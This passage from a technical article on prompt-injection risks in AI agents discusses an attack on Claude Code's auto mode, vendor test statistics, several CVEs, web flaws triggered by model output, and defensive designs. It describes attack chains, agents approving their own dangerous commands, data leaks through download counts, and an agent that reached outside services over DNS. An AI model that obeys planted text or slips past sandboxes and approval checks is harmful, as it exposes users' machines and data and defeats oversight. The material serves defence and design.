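Nothing on the site told Claude to do any of this. Willison (2026) first discussed the attack as prompt injection, then accepted a reader's correction and called it "more of a confused environment attack", because the model never followed an instruction from the attacker. Removing every instruction from the page would therefore not have prevented the attack. Crosley points out in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that a classifier that judges one command at a time has much the same problem, since fetching a page, unpacking a folder and running a script are all normal steps. In a few runs Claude noticed the compromise and tried to stop the attacker's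 process, but auto mode blocked that command.

The widely reported 80% success rate rests on five runs. According to Cyber Security News' *Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode Hijacked via Prompt Injection*, the main chain worked in 3 of 5 runs, as did a second version, and a version that wrote files outside the project folder worked in 4 of 5. By the exact binomial method, 3 of 5 is compatible with a true rate from 15% to 95%, and 4 of 5 with 28% to 99%. Rehberger warns that the samples are small. They are still enough to prove that the attack works, and someone who can lure many developers to a page doesn't need an 80% success rate. The attack depended on the agent having the user's privileges and open internet access.

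### Anthropic's answer and the case against it

Anthropic told Rehberger that the behaviour was working as designed and closed his report as "Informative". According to Crosley's summary, Anthropic regards auto mode as a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, which it doesn't expect to catch a deliberate chain of individually harmless steps. The real boundary is operating-system isolation combined with control of outgoing network traffic.

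Rehberger recommends the same isolation. He also calls it a mixed message for Anthropic to publicise a 0.00% success rate for injection attacks and then treat a working attack as out of scope. When it announced the new default, the company reported that none of 720 injection attempts had succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode. Willison quotes Thariq, an Anthropic employee, who wrote that the announcement should have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta" (the trifecta is a combination of three capabilities, discussed below).

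The 720 attempts consisted of 72 scenarios with ten runs each. The testing firm, Trajectory Labs, had optimised the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, rather than against Opus 5 with its classifier. Because ten runs of one scenario are not independent, the upper bound on the success rate should be calculated from the 72 scenarios. No attack succeeded in any of them, so the 95% upper bound is about 4%, and it applies only to attacks of the kind tested.

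The zero success rate in auto mode is also poor evidence of what the classifier adds, because the same attacks rarely worked without it. With permission checks switched off and no additional safeguards, they succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against the latest Claude models. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative about this type of safeguard, since an automatic reviewer in OpenAI's coding agent cut the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%.

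Other figures in Anthropic's announcement are less reassuring than the zero. After two weeks of work with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, the classifier still missed 7% of a set of synthetic attacks. In a separate study, it let through 11% of the clearly dangerous commands. The announcement warns that auto mode "does not eliminate risk", but its specific advice is to review high-stakes changes to production systems, which doesn't cover a developer who wants a web page summarised. Anthropic is right about what a classifier can do, but Rehberger has the stronger argument about what the company told users, who needed to hear about isolation when the default changed.

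Since Claude Code's release of 1 September, auto mode no longer automatically approves attempts to fetch cloud credentials or evade network limits, and it asks before the first read outside the working folders. Crosley observes that the release notes contain no claim that either change would have stopped Rehberger's chain.

### A film library with an unrestricted command tool

MoviePilot is an open-source program for managing films and television series. Its agent reads web pages, search results and torrent descriptions, all of which strangers can write. (Torrents are files that users share directly between their computers.) The agent also has a tool that runs any command on the host machine with the administrator's authority. vuln.today's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a list of flaws filed under CWE-1427, includes the resulting vulnerability as CVE-2026-77931.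 An attacker without an account can poison content that the agent reads while answering an administrator's request, causing the model to call the command tool. The flaw has a severity of 8.7 out of 10, and the entry records no public exploit code.

MoviePilot checked commands against a denylist of dangerous ones, but the tool skipped this check if a parameter marked the command as confirmed, and the model could set that parameter itself. Amazon's Strands Agents Tools had the same flaw, with a parameter that switched off the request for human consent. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, describes a related failure in an agent called ms-agent, where attackers could word a command so that the denylist didn't match it.

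vuln.today labels flaws that have a patch, such as the one in Strands, and CVE-2026-77931 has no such label. The entry gives 3.1.5 as the last affected version and mentions no change to the input, the tool or the permission. Of the three, filtering the input would help least, because other wordings would remain. A better command tool would offer a few fixed operations, such as renaming a film or rescanning a folder, with parameters that ordinary code can check. If the program really needs general commands, the confirmation should come from a button that only a person can press.

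If a torrent description and the bridge story both contained a request to delete every file on the machine, the digest service would at worst produce an odd summary, because its model can't delete anything. In MoviePilot, the same request could erase the machine's files, even if both programs used the same model and it was equally likely to obey in each. Other entries in vuln.today's list fall between these extremes.

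| Program | What its model can do after reading outside text | What a planted request could cost |
|---|---|---|
| Digest service | Write three sentences | An absurd or false summary |
| OpenHuman, before version 0.57.13 | Send email and messages from the user's accounts, by default every 20 minutes, with no approval | Private data, or messages in the user's name |
| LangAlpha, through 2026.09.07 | Run commands in a sandbox that also contains secrets | The secrets |
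| Vibe-Trading, 0.1.0 to 0.1.6 | Run any command, with full rights inside the supplied container | Everything in the container |
| MoviePilot, through 3.1.5 | Run any command on the host | The host |

OpenHuman had an approval step, but its developers designed it to treat actions outside a live chat as approved in advance, so the background jobs that read strangers' emails were exempt.

### Model output as a page, a query or a link

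A summary can carry an attack even when the program gives the model no tool for running commands. In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) trace model output into the operations behind several long-known web flaws. They argue that the model usually passes an attacker's text to code that trusts it, rather than creating the flaw itself.

Cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a script to run in someone else's browser, is the standard risk when a program inserts text as HTML. In an example from DeepSeek's chat page, a prompt asked the model to decode some encoded text. The answer was HTML containing a script, and the page displayed it without escaping, so the script could read the user's login token. An input filter looking for HTML tags would have found none, because the prompt contained them only in encoded form.

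Line 19 of the digest service has the same flaw, but most mail programs don't run scripts. If the developer later published old digests on a website without escaping them there too, a script in a stored summary could run in every visitor's browser.

Mail-merge software introduces another risk because it fills in a subscriber's name by evaluating expressions in a template. If the developer pastes the summary into the template before the software evaluates it, the software may execute an expression that the model wrote. The developer can avoid this by passing the summary in as a value, like the name.

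Links are dangerous when the program opens them itself. If the digest service fetched a link from the summary to make a preview picture, an article could supply the address of a machine inside the company's network, as a hostile feed can on line 4. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built an application with this kind of flaw and tried five attacks on seven models. Susceptibility varied substantially between models, but the flaw was in the application, so changing the model would not fix it.

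The parameterised queries praised earlier protect a program only if the programmer wrote the query. In one study that Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe, a chatbot wrote its own SQL and had access to every table, so a plain English request was enough to get the users' records. An attacker could also store a record whose text made the chatbot tell later visitors that there were no job postings. Limiting the database account's rights would prevent the theft but not the false answer.

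### Designs for a model that obeys the attacker

If sanitising fails, the model may follow any instructions in the article. Developers can limit the damage in advance by applying least privilege, as Trail of Bits advised after its Comet audit.

For a coding agent, this means a container or virtual machine that holds none of the developer's passwords and can contact only a few approved servers. The drawback is that the agent can't read documentation or install software from anywhere else. It can still damage the files it is working on and leak any data the approved servers accept. Miggo's *CVE 2026 54316* describes how Claude Code had pre-approved all of huggingface.co for page reads, although anyone can publish files there. An attacker could have had the agent encode stolen data in its choice of files to download, then read the data from the site's download counts. An agent may also be able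 to get around the restrictions through DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. Crosley recounts how one of OpenAI's agents used it to reach an outside chatbot in September 2026.

A reading model with a fixed output format suits simpler tasks. It has no tools, and ordinary code rejects any reply outside the format. A news service for commuters might accept one of eight topics and one of three levels of urgency. An article could then produce only 24 outputs, none of which contains a link or a command. Text planted in the article could still get it marked as urgent, and the service would lose all information beyond the topic and urgency. If the developer adds a free-text field to recover some of it, that field can carry a payload to the next program or person.

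If Claude Code had given Rehberger's site to such a reader, the reader would have reported an error and stopped. It would also stop at every legitimate site with a misconfigured server, and users value agents partly because they work around such obstacles.

An agent that has to act can separate the model that plans from the model that reads. Suppose a user asks it to email Priya a summary of the bridge story:

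1. The planning model, which has seen only the user's request, lists the steps: fetch the story, summarise it, send the summary to Priya.
2. Ordinary code fetches the story and gives it to a reading model without tools.
3. The code stores the summary under a label. The planning model can refer to the label but never receives the text.
4. The code looks up Priya's address in the user's contacts and sends her the stored text.

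A planted sentence can change what Priya reads, but it can't change the recipient or add a step. However, the plan can't respond to anything in the story, so the agent can't carry out a request such as "do what the plumber's email asks", which requires it to obey outside text. The separation fails if the address comes from the untrusted page, or if a developer passes the summary back to the planning model to make the agent more flexible.

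A third approach restricts combinations of capabilities. Willison (2026) calls private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out the "lethal trifecta". Hostile text can make an agent with all three leak the data, as EchoLeak did with Copilot. The rule is therefore to withhold at least one of the three unless a person approves what the agent sends. Each restriction limits what the agent can do. A mail assistant that can't send anything can summarise the inbox but not reply. If it reads only colleagues' emails, it can reply to them but can't handle customers' messages. A research agent without access to private files can browse the web but can't use the company's own figures.

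Outgoing channels are easy to overlook because just opening a page can leak data, as it did in Comet. Anthropic lets Claude's page-reading tool open only exact addresses that the user typed or Claude's search tool returned, so the model can't add private data to an address. Willison had admired this design, but in July 2026 he reported that Ayush Paul had found a hole in it. The rule also protects only against data theft, and MoviePilot's agent could wreck its host without sending any data out.

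The exception for human approval offers less protection than it seems to. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, though most of those commands were probably harmless. In its controlled study, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary prompts. Only 13.6% refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. About 17% of testers refused when the command came early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic was making a case for its product. Even so, it would be unwise to rely on approvals given late in a long session.

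The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. Many of those rejections may concern quality rather than safety, but they suggest that people read a plan more closely than a line of code. A program should therefore ask for approval only rarely, and show exactly what it will send and to whom.

### The digest service redesigned

The digest service's model already has no tools, so the redesign deals with what a summary can contain and what the rest of the program can access.

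- The developer splits the service into two programs. The reader fetches articles, calls the model and writes to one database table. It can contact only the newspapers, the model provider and the database, and it holds no subscriber addresses. The sender has the addresses and the mail password, but it can't open web pages and never calls a model.
- Each model call contains one article and nothing about subscribers. Checkboxes replace the free-text box for preferred topics, and the sender does the filtering.
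- The sender keeps the audit's fixes for escaping and links, and prints the newspaper's name.
- The weekly round-up lists stored summaries by topic, without a second model call.

The model now returns a topic and three sentences as JSON, and the reader passes the reply through this function:

```
function check(reply) {
  const r = JSON.parse(reply);
  if (Object.keys(r).sort().join() !== "sentences,topic") return null;
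  if (!TOPICS.includes(r.topic)) return null;
  if (!Array.isArray(r.sentences) || r.sentences.length !== 3) return null;
  const sentences = r.sentences.map(s => clean(String(s)));
  if (sentences.some(s => s.length > 250 || ADDRESS.test(s))) return null;
  return { topic: r.topic, sentences };
}
```

`ADDRESS` is a pattern for web and email addresses, and `clean` is the earlier filter for invisible characters, which runs after parsing and before any search of the text. If the function returns `null` or fails with an error, subscribers get the headline and link without a summary.

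Subscribers can no longer describe their interests in their own words, and the round-up becomes a list instead of an account of the week. A few legitimate summaries will disappear because they mention a website. The table shows what could still happen if the model followed every instruction in an article.

| Attempt | Result after the redesign |
|---|---|
| Put a working link or image in the email | Blocked, unless `ADDRESS` misses an unusual form of address |
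| Give a phone number, or spell out a web address in words | Succeeds |
| Report that the bridge has collapsed | Succeeds, under the newspaper's name |
| Appear under the wrong topic | Succeeds, within the fixed list |
| Suppress its own summary | Succeeds, but the headline and link remain |
| Change the summary of another article | Blocked by the separate calls |
| Obtain subscribers' addresses | Blocked, because neither the model nor the reader has them |
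| Influence the weekly round-up | The sentences reappear, but no model reads them |

The phone number is probably the most useful of these to a criminal, who could invent a road toll and give a number for paying it. The developer could hold back summaries that contain phone numbers, but that would also hold back police appeals that include one. An editor who read the digest before it went out would probably notice a strange toll or a summary in rhyme, but would have to ring the council to catch a false report of a collapse.
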